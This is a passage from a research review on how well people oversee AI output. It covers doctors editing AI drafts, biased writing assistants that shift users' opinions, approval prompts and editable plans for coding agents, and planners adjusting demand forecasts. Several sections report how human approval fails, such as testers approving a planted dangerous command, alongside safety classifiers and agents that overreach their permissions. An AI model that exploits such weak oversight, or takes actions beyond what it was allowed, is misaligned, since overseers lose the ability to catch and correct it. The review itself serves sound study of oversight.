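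At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. So for each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the doctors changed something but left the error in. In a log of their work, these doctors would look like active reviewers using their right to edit. Only one doctor caught and corrected all four errors. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

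With only 20 doctors, each accounts for 5 percentage points. Medical Economics describes no comparison group, so it isn't clear how many errors the doctors would have made if they had written the replies themselves or could only have accepted or rejected the drafts. A doctor who rejected a draft would have had to write her own reply, which might have made her think through the child's symptoms from the beginning. The exercise also required the doctors to deal with every draft, but *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that staff at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of theirs.

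#### Why polished text gets fewer edits

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked people with research experience to prepare abstracts for an imaginary conference. Some received an AI-written abstract and others received a human-written one. The researchers told only some participants in each group where the text came from.

Participants who didn't know the source made fewer changes to the AI-written abstracts than to the human-written ones, often because they found them more readable. When participants knew the source, the difference disappeared, mainly because they edited the human-written abstracts less. A second group of participants then decided which abstracts to accept, and their decisions did not depend on whether an AI or a person had written the original.

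Fewer edits may therefore have been the right response to text that needed less work. Hazra and colleagues did not test whether people overlooked factual errors in the smoother abstracts. But if readability reduces editing, a proposer can make a bad step less likely to be corrected by writing it well, even if the reviewer has every right on the list, from the veto to free editing.

#### How much of a draft survives editing

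Even people who want an AI draft to sound like them leave much of it unchanged. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 81 people who wrote texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apologies. Participants wrote some of the texts entirely themselves. For the others, they supplied the details, a language model wrote a draft, and they spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves.

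Baumler and colleagues then measured the style of each text with software that can recognise authors by their writing habits. Editing moved the drafts away from the AI's style and towards each person's own, but the edited drafts were still closer to the AI's style than to the person's unaided writing. They also resembled other people's edited drafts more than they resembled the same person's unaided writing.

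The participants, however, rated their edited texts as just as representative of their style as the ones they had written from scratch. Editors can't feel this kind of anchoring, which suggests that asking reviewers whether a result reflects their wishes is a poor test of control.

Participants surely chose to keep some of the AI's style. A couple may be happy with vows a little smoother than their usual prose, and keeping the AI's rhythm harms nobody. The study measured style rather than content, and the model had no aim that conflicted with the writer's, so the study can't show whether people would be as willing to keep a sentence that committed them to something.

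### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

AI suggestions can also influence the content of what people write. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) showed this with 1,506 people, who each wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote without help. The others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the assistant argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

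Participants had about as much freedom as an editor can have. They could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another, ignore it or write the opposite. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. The remaining quarter mixed the two, typically with a few words from the participant and the rest from the assistant.

The assistant still influenced what people wrote. Sentences by people whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those by the unaided group to argue that social media is good for society. The assistant critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Haste explains part of the effect, since it was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still clear among those who took four to six minutes.

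In a survey after the task, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinions by a similar amount the other way. Both effects were about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual standards of psychology. What participants said they had believed before the task also differed slightly with the assistant they had used, so some may have forgotten that they had changed their minds.

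Most participants didn't notice that the assistant's suggestions favoured one side, so they had no reason to edit out the bias. Only 30% of those who disagreed with that side, and 10% of those who agreed with it, said the suggestions were unbalanced.

In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues repeated the test in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing in education and voting by people with felony convictions (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). The opinions people expressed in their writing and in a later survey again moved towards the AI's position, and most people were unaware of the bias.

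The team also warned some participants about it before they wrote and others afterwards, but "nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American. Autocomplete is not a high-risk system, but the result makes it doubtful that the awareness of automation bias the EU's AI Act calls for would be enough to protect an overseer.

#### Do editors come to own the AI's view?

People's own opinions do shift somewhat towards the AI's side, though it is less clear why. The assistant may have shown people arguments they hadn't considered. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the posts leaned towards the AI's side from the first sentence instead of drifting there as the arguments accumulated. They also point to self-perception theory, which holds that people without firm opinions work out what they think by observing what they do, so someone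 who has just written in praise of social media may conclude that she likes it.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with an opinionated assistant shift from drawing ideas out of their own memory to judging and elaborating on the ideas it presents, which the paper calls *reactive writing*. On this account, a person becomes a reviewer even though she still has full freedom to write. The AI holds much of the proposal power because its suggestion arrives before her own idea does.

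The length of each suggestion may also matter. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) reviews earlier research which found that AI suggestions influence people's opinions more when the suggestions are as long as a paragraph. An agent that gives the user a complete plan to edit makes a much longer suggestion than an autocomplete tool does, although a ten-step migration plan contains fewer opinions for an engineer to absorb.

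If self-perception is the cause, limiting people to accepting or rejecting a finished post should offer some protection, because they don't compose any of the arguments. Jakesch and colleagues had no group that could only accept or reject, and none that only read the AI's arguments, so their experiment can't separate the effect of writing from the effect of reading. They also surveyed people soon after the task and chose a subject on which few would have firm views, so the effect may be weaker or shorter-lived in other settings.

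These assistants consistently pushed towards one side, like the biased proposers in the bargaining models, so they are a better guide to an AI with its own aims than the hand-written errors about emissions are. But an assistant trained on acceptances could also learn which suggestions a particular writer would accept and be rewarded for changing the writer's mind, and neither happened with these assistants.

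There is also evidence that people can absorb an AI's bias through a binary choice, without writing or editing anything. In an experiment described in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at 12 faces and decided whether they were mostly happy or mostly sad. They then saw a biased AI's answer and could keep their own answer or switch to the AI's. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched about 33% of the time, and working with it increased the bias in their own judgements.

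The participants had also recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's, the safeguard that the European Data Protection Supervisor describes, but this evidently didn't fully protect them. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) varied the timing directly in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. People judging criminal defendants saw an AI's advice either before or after giving their own verdict, and wrong advice again affected human judgement. Recording an answer first still preserves the reviewer's initial judgement, so an auditor can at least see how often she changes her mind and in which direction.

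## Experiments on people supervising agents: approving actions and editing plans

An agent's steps depend on one another, whereas someone checking figures in a table can get one wrong without affecting the next. If each of 30 steps has a 2% chance of going wrong, there is a 45% chance that at least one does, and the agent may base all its later steps on the error. A step that looks harmless may also do damage because of what came before it. For example, cancelling the lease on an old server is usually routine, but it could lose data if the agent skipped a table when copying the database.

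Supervisors have little time for each step, since people use agents to free themselves for other work. In the interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped the reasoning their agents displayed because it took too long to read. One said that following an agent too closely turned the user into "more of a maintainer of AI". In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues had people watch an agent use websites with manipulative designs, such as preselected consent settings, and let them override it. Their oversight helped the agent avoid more of these designs, but it also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

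### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people use a veto over single commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

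Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, caught the command. The classifier behind Claude Code's automatic mode, which reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and missed six that testers caught. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have caught 943, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

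Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt's position was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who clicked through quickly from the start.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published when announcing that automatic mode would become the default for most individual and team plans. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and developers who could lose their own work might read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers and the classifier refused in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by refusing everything. The classifier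 clearly doesn't refuse everything, since only about 10% of sessions at one company included a refusal.

Even with those reservations, 13.6% is very low for a command whose danger was visible in the prompt. Being able to edit the command would not have helped the other 910 testers, who apparently saw nothing to change.

### Better evidence for a yes-or-no decision

Often the approval prompt doesn't show the danger. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks permission to send that file. The user has approved the recipient, and the file's name is unremarkable. To see the problem, she has to connect the request with her instruction and with the earlier copying step, which she may never have looked at.

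*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer approved or denied 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
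| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would lead to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. Arranging it better may have helped further, but this is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last screen than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

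People also refused more legitimate requests as the screens became more informative. If the rates in the table held and only 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe, people using the best screen would stop three more unsafe requests than people using the short description, but they would also block about 58 more legitimate ones. The volunteers could only approve or deny, so someone who spotted the invoice rows had to block the whole message. Someone able to edit the message could have replaced the file with the totals and still sent the auditor what he needed.

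The rates would probably not hold if unsafe requests were that rare. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation would then become the main risk. In their experiment, every second request was unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers met only one dangerous command in a whole session, and 86% of them approved it.

The software that traced the evidence for the best screen could also block actions by itself. In a separate test without people, it cut the runs in which one agent carried out an unsafe action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software handle the cases it can decide and sending people the cases where it lacks evidence. That would also give each person fewer prompts to read.

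#### Looking for errors after the work is done

Better-organised evidence can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on how people find errors in the records of a web-browsing agent.

In the first study, participants could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and approve important actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Some participants wanted an option besides accepting or rejecting when the agent asked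 them to approve an action.

The third study compared the usual record of steps with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Each participant judged four finished answers, two right and two wrong, with each display. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old display and 37 with the new one.

The gain of two came entirely from people rejecting fewer right answers. The paper's figures imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed one, their average confidence in the wrong answer was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. These numbers are rough because the study had so few people. Hossain and colleagues, however, found that confidence matched accuracy slightly better with their best screen than with the log.

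Participants in the second study often explained that they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

### Rewriting a plan before it runs

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested editable plans with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5, a model developers have long since replaced. In a simulation, the agent planned and then carried out six everyday tasks. Three of its plans were perfect and three had faults.

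About half the participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps in the plan. The others had to take the plan as it was. In each group, some participants also supervised the execution, approving or changing each action, while the rest left it to the agent. The table covers the people who left the execution to the agent.

| Task | Plan quality out of 5, as written | Plan quality when people could edit | Correct results with the plan as written | Correct results when people could edit |
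|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Paying a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| Booking a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
| Setting alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Booking flights | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Planning a trip | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and together they deleted 394 steps and added 183. Their edits lowered the average quality of the plans, and all three perfect plans got worse. The exception was the currency plan, which put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Some people split the step and got the right result, which nobody could do without being able to edit. Differences in correct results were statistically significant only for the currency and alarm tasks.

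These figures may understate the harm, because He and colleagues excluded four people as outliers for producing more than three low-quality plans out of six. But some of the lost quality was specific to the experiment's set-up. Each main step had to contain exactly one action, and breaking that rule lowered a plan's score even if a person would have understood the plan.

Among people who could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each of the three faulty plans to produce the right outcome. Being able to edit did not significantly improve people's judgement of which plans to trust. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure misled people.

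The group that couldn't edit plans couldn't reject them either, so the experiment compares editing with having no say. A veto would have protected the perfect plans from bad edits, as long as people accepted those plans, but it could not have repaired the currency plan. Each task also had a right answer fixed in advance, so the experiment could not test edits that add a wish the agent doesn't know about, such as keeping an old database for a month.

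### Changing steps while the agent works

*Cocoa* (2024) describes a system for work where people do have such knowledge. Researchers ask an agent for help with an open question in their project notes, and it proposes a plan. They can rewrite any step, do it themselves, or correct the agent's output before it continues. If an edit makes the later steps incoherent, the agent replaces them, so a person who changes step two can also cause the agent to rewrite steps three to five.

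In a laboratory study, 16 researchers used Cocoa for one question and an ordinary chat with the same agent for another. With Cocoa, they edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed, took over or reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted 4. They rated Cocoa easier to steer than the chat (a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3), but about as easy to use, and they did not find its results more useful. They could also correct the agent by typing in the chat, so the study compares two ways of making changes. It also relied on the researchers' own ratings, and people's sense of control can be inaccurate, as the experiment on wedding vows and apologies showed.

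Most participants in the laboratory gave every step to the agent, partly because they were curious about what it could do. When seven of them used Cocoa on real projects for a week, they kept more steps for themselves, often those involving strategic decisions, close reading or the central idea of the research. A single laboratory session may therefore underestimate how much of the work people will choose to do themselves when they have the option.

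*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far corrections can rescue tasks that an agent has failed. Its system, which operates ordinary desktop programs, keeps completed steps fixed and lets the user change only the remaining ones. The user can edit the plan, type an instruction or draw on a screenshot. After an instruction or a drawing, the system proposes a revised plan for the user to approve.

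The agent first attempted 38 difficult tasks alone and fell short on 26. When the paper's first author, who knew the system thoroughly, intervened in those 26, 23 improved, including 17 that succeeded completely. Each task took two interventions on average, and most were brief. Venkatesan and colleagues present the result as an upper bound on what such corrections can achieve.

Even this upper bound may be too high, because there was no comparison group of tasks that the agent simply tried again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed all 38 tasks in earlier tests, but 12 succeeded without any help when the agent ran them in Plover. Some of the 17 rescued tasks might therefore have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

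### Comments where edits were possible

Developers who could edit a plan themselves mostly told the agent what to change instead. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes a review screen that shows a coding agent's plan along with its assumptions, main decisions and the tests it should pass. Sixteen people, most of them working developers, planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the built-in planning mode of Claude Code or Codex.

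With Waypoint, people left 56 comments, changed eight tests or other completion criteria, and edited the plan directly only twice. In practice, they were rejecting and giving reasons, which leaves the agent with most of the power to propose. Of the 83 separate points people raised, 73 appeared in the plans they accepted, and the agents answered another eight without changing the plan.

The comments people made with Waypoint dealt with more important matters than their requests in the built-in modes. They asked for tests or other evidence 20 times with Waypoint and 6 times in the built-in modes. They corrected or added required behaviour 15 times with Waypoint and 7 times in the built-in modes, where they more often asked for changes to how the plan was presented. Reviewing and revising took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without, including the time the agent spent on revisions.

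Felder and colleagues then had the agents carry out all 32 accepted plans. The agents followed 31 of the 33 changes that people had made with Waypoint, but only 11 of the 18 made with the built-in modes. But Waypoint also told the agent to record evidence that it had met each criterion, which may explain the difference better than anything the reviewers did. Every version passed the researchers' tests of the required features, including one whose agent had stopped before building the web and mobile parts of the plan.

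People felt more in control with Waypoint and were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did no better in a short quiz on the code and the plan. In seven of the 32 sessions, they raised no points. This matches interviews held before the study, in which five of ten practitioners said they had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the finished code. Accepting such plans is a reasonable way to save time if people do inspect the code, but one of the ten barely looked at finished code because they had already seen the plan.

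### Whole plans, single actions and the steps between

A supervisor who looks only at the finished work may find that an early error has spoiled most of it. If the agent goes wrong in step three of 30, it may have to redo the 27 steps that follow. If the supervisor checked after every five steps, the agent would have to redo only two. Checking every step would waste less of the agent's work but take much more of the supervisor's time.

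Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, modelled when people should check an agent's work. They observed that people confirm the result, look for the first error, correct it and have the agent redo what follows. Their model places checkpoints to minimise the expected time for this whole process. In a test with 48 people who tried both arrangements, the checkpoints cut task completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred them. The participants' only job was to monitor the agent and repair its mistakes, so the results offer little evidence about how many errors a distracted person would miss.

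Another way to ask people less often is to have them set rules in advance, each giving one verdict on a whole class of actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which went beyond what it should have done. People who decided case by case approved 40% of the overreaching actions. Those who first wrote four rules were less well protected. In the initial sample, their arrangement blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (95% interval: 10 to 40 points), though only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A likely reason for the gap is that people writing rules have to foresee actions that people deciding case by case can see.

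Some systems also let people edit single actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a plain confirmation or hand control back so that a person can change an action's details before it runs. In a study by He and colleagues, some participants had a similar option and used it heavily. They specified actions themselves 445 times and gave the agent written feedback 254 times, almost the reverse of what the developers did with Waypoint. One reason may be that choosing an action from a list and filling in its details is much easier than rewriting part of a software plan. Another may be that GPT-3.5 was worse at acting on feedback than the models in Waypoint.

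The same experiment comes closest to comparing control over plans with control over actions. The average share of correct results was 54% with no human involvement, 47% when people could only edit the plan, 53% when they could only approve or change single actions, and 56% when they could do both. These averages did not differ significantly.

Control over single actions helped significantly with the trip, where the plan was perfect but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who had the plan as written, 23% of those who supervised the execution got a correct result, compared with 6% of those who didn't. For the currency task, supervising the actions didn't help unless people could also edit the plan, because the plan had no step for the missing transaction and so the agent never asked anyone to approve it.

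## Records from coding agents, clinics and forecasting

Developers working on their own projects refuse plans far more often than single commands. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The company takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an earlier approval rate of 93% for permission prompts.

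### What a 97% approval rate can mean

A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was safe. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and two users approve all the safe ones. If one user catches every dangerous command and the other catches only 13.6%, as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did, their approval rates will differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The approval rate is therefore almost no evidence of how many dangerous commands people catch.

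At that rate of danger, users who reject 30 commands in 1,000 must be rejecting at least 29 safe ones. They may reject these because the agent has misunderstood the task or because they prefer another method. In either case, they are using the veto to steer the agent.

Developers also choose which tasks to give agents. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers working on production software usually gave agents small, well-defined tasks that took about a minute or less. People who give an agent only the tasks they expect it to do well will probably approve most of its work.

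Researchers can't tell careful approval from careless approval without knowing which actions people should have refused. Anthropic came closer to identifying those actions by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in automatic mode.

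This is weak evidence against manual approval. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on what the software flags. If it flagged more trivial incidents in automatic mode, serious harm would make up a smaller share of the flagged sessions in that mode even if it was just as common overall.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

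A plan gives the reviewer more to object to than a single command does. If people object to 3% of the steps in a plan, the same rate at which they reject commands, and reject any plan that contains a step they object to, they will reject 39% of sixteen-step plans. So people could reject plans this much more often than commands even if they examined every step and command equally carefully.

Anthropic also doesn't define a "rejected" plan. If the figure includes plans that users sent back with comments, users may have mostly liked many of the 39%. In the extreme case, where users revised every rejected plan until they accepted it, a 39% rejection rate would mean an average of about 1.6 versions per accepted plan.

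Sending back a plan causes little delay because the agent hasn't started work and can soon offer another version, whereas refusing a command interrupts a job under way. Users may also find plans easier to judge, since a plan often concerns what they want, while a command concerns how to do it. Those who ask for plans may also have larger tasks or be more careful.

People can reject many plans without reading them closely. Six of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or let them through. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but checked the code line by line. Another skipped a section that would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. A third had learned from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Felder and colleagues also cite research that followed reviewers of agents' code over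 time. With repeated exposure, they approved more of the code and left fewer comments on individual lines.

### From approving to interrupting

Many users of Claude Code have set it to show fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking, according to Anthropic. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which had much the same effect because these programs can run almost any code. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

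These standing permissions make the 97% approval rate harder to interpret. If people allow routine commands in advance, the remaining prompts should contain a larger share of unusual commands, which makes the rate more worrying. But people who turn prompts off are not counted, and those who remain may be more careful. Anthropic gives no breakdown that would separate the two effects.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how oversight changed with experience in late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was the default in Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% among people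 with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Interruptions nearly doubled, but about 91% of experienced users' turns still ran without one. Some of the increase may replace rejections, since someone who approves each action can reject the next one and has little need to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and people who disliked the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session.

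People mostly interrupt the agent to steer it. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements. Preventing a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons.

An interruption gives weaker protection than a veto, because the agent may already have acted. The user also has to be watching, since half of all turns end within about 45 seconds. Interrupting late matters less if the damage can be undone. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude judged reversibility from individual actions and their context, without seeing what happened afterwards.

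The agent also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. In 35% of these cases, it offers the user a choice of approaches.

None of these figures shows whether the interruptions were justified or what would have happened without them. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That is encouraging, but interventions may have fallen because the agent needed less help, because people were less watchful, or both.

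### Plans that engineers approved and code they abandoned

The software company Atlassian gave its engineers more power to edit in HULA, a system that writes a plan for a programming task and then the code. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers used it over two months in 2024. Before approving a plan, an engineer could change the list of files, edit the planned changes to each file, or add instructions and have the system write a new plan.

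| Stage | Tasks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer asked for a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produced one | 527 | 79% |
| The engineer approved it | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| The engineer submitted the code for colleagues to review | 95 | 25% |
| The team added it to the product | 56 | 59% |

Engineers approved 82% of the plans but submitted only a quarter of the resulting code. Approving a plan carried little risk because they could throw the code away, so many may have approved plans just to see what the agent would write.

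Other evidence suggests that many plans were mediocre. Of 109 engineers who answered a survey, only 41% agreed that the planned changes accurately matched the task. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also ran HULA without human help on 369 tasks that Atlassian's engineers had already finished. On average, it identified 30% of the files the engineers had changed, and it found exactly the right set for only 15% of the tasks. If the live plans had similar gaps, engineers either repaired many plans before approving them or approved them with the gaps, but the study doesn't count edits, so it can't show which.

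The missing count also makes it hard to compare HULA with Claude Code. An engineer who corrects step nine in HULA and continues counts as an approval, while a Claude Code user who asks the agent for the same correction may count as a rejection. HULA's lower rejection rate, 18% against 39% for Claude Code, could reflect people editing instead of rejecting. The 18% also includes engineers who simply didn't continue, so it isn't an exact count of refusals.

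### Message drafts in clinics

Clinicians who answer patients' messages have a better fallback than most people who review AI proposals, because they can write the reply themselves. In the systems American hospitals use, an AI draft appears with the patient's message, and the clinician can edit it or start with an empty reply.

Clinicians ignore most drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collects results from several live trials. Clinicians used 12% of the drafts in one trial, an average of 20% in another, and 17.5% in a third, by Afshar and colleagues. In a follow-up to the third trial that added nurses, the figure was 35.8%. At the New York health system where staff used 19.4% of drafts, use rose from 12% to 20% after developers improved the instructions to the model, according to *Utilization of Generative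 AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*.

These percentages depend on the denominator. The New York system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. The 19.4% is presumably the share of replies that used a draft, because if it were the share of all drafts, staff would have used one for nearly every reply they sent.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that drafts in live trials almost always needed editing before clinicians could send them. In the trial by Afshar and colleagues, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In examples from a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues, doctors kept the pleasantries and rewrote the substance.

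The clinicians in these trials seem much more careful than the doctors in the simulation, where each faulty draft was sent unedited by at least 35% of the doctors. Perhaps this is because clinicians at work can ignore a poor draft. But the trials don't report how often a wrong statement remained after editing.

Editing doesn't clearly save time either. In Tai-Seale and colleagues' study, which had comparison groups, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, spent no less time replying and sent longer messages. In a trial by Garcia and colleagues with 162 clinicians, reading and writing times were unchanged from before the trial, though clinicians reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. In New York, drafts cut patients' wait for an answer by 6.76%, but staff needed slightly more steps to send it.

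A clinician spends time reading a draft even if she then ignores it. Suppose reading a draft takes 15 seconds, and starting from a good one saves a minute of writing, after allowing for edits. She has to use at least a quarter of the drafts to avoid losing time overall. If she uses 20%, she loses an average of three seconds per message.

Clinicians may still be right to ignore most drafts. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the AI's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Finding out whether clinicians ignore the right drafts would require checking both the unused drafts and the sent messages for errors.

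### Adjusting forecasts of demand

For decades, companies have used software to predict how much of each product customers will buy next month, and have let planners change the figure if they think they know better. Researchers can later compare both the software's forecast and the edited one with actual demand. The records from coding agents and clinics mostly lack a right answer and a comparison with no human edit.

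In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues studied more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Planners' adjustments improved average accuracy at three of the companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

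An earlier article on the same companies, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), reports that planners at a food company adjusted 91% of the forecasts, and that those at a pharmaceutical company spent about 80 working hours a month in meetings to review them. Across the three companies that were not retailers, this work cut the average error by only 3.6 percentage points.

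Fildes and Goodwin think large adjustments do better because planners have to answer for them if they are wrong, so they usually have a good reason for making them, such as a sales promotion missing from the software's data. Planners seemed to make many small changes mainly to show that they were doing their jobs. A consultant also told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings adjust more of the forecasts they see early and approve the later ones with little scrutiny, which suggests that approval fatigue also affects people who can edit.

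In an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, letting people change a model's forecasts slightly made them more willing to use it. A similar limit would have blocked these planners' most useful edits and allowed only their least useful ones. But the planners sometimes knew things the model didn't, unlike the people in the experiment.

A veto would have served the planners badly in those cases. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 600 units and the planner expects a promotion to add 200. If she can only accept the forecast or reject it and use last year's figure of 550, she is better off accepting 600, even though she expects it to be too low. If she can edit the forecast, she can change it to 800.

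Fildes and Goodwin calculate that a ban on upward adjustments would have improved accuracy at the three companies by over 20 percentage points instead of 3.6. The ban would have left planners with a power like that of American governors who may reduce a sum in a spending bill but not raise it. The calculation assumes that planners would have made the same downward adjustments under the ban. Fildes and Goodwin consider a complete ban unrealistic for most companies.

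#### When an edit only looks like a mistake

The retailer's four planners had over 26,000 forecasts a week and adjusted only about 8% of them. Upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction.

The planners were often deciding how much stock to hold so that the shops would rarely run out, rather than predicting demand. If the software forecast sales of 500 units, they might write 550 to leave a margin. The higher number was often wrong as a prediction, but it was a reasonable way to keep shelves full.

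The researchers had judged the edits by their accuracy as predictions, but the planners were adding a margin. The planners were also partly to blame, because they called their figures "forecasts", which could mislead colleagues, and had never worked out how large a margin they needed. Their case shows that a log of edits is hard to interpret without the reviewer's reasons, because an edit that makes a prediction less accurate may serve a purpose that the system doesn't account for.

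#### Later evidence on private knowledge

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved results for only just over half of the products. Large downward adjustments again did well, while upward ones did badly. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues.

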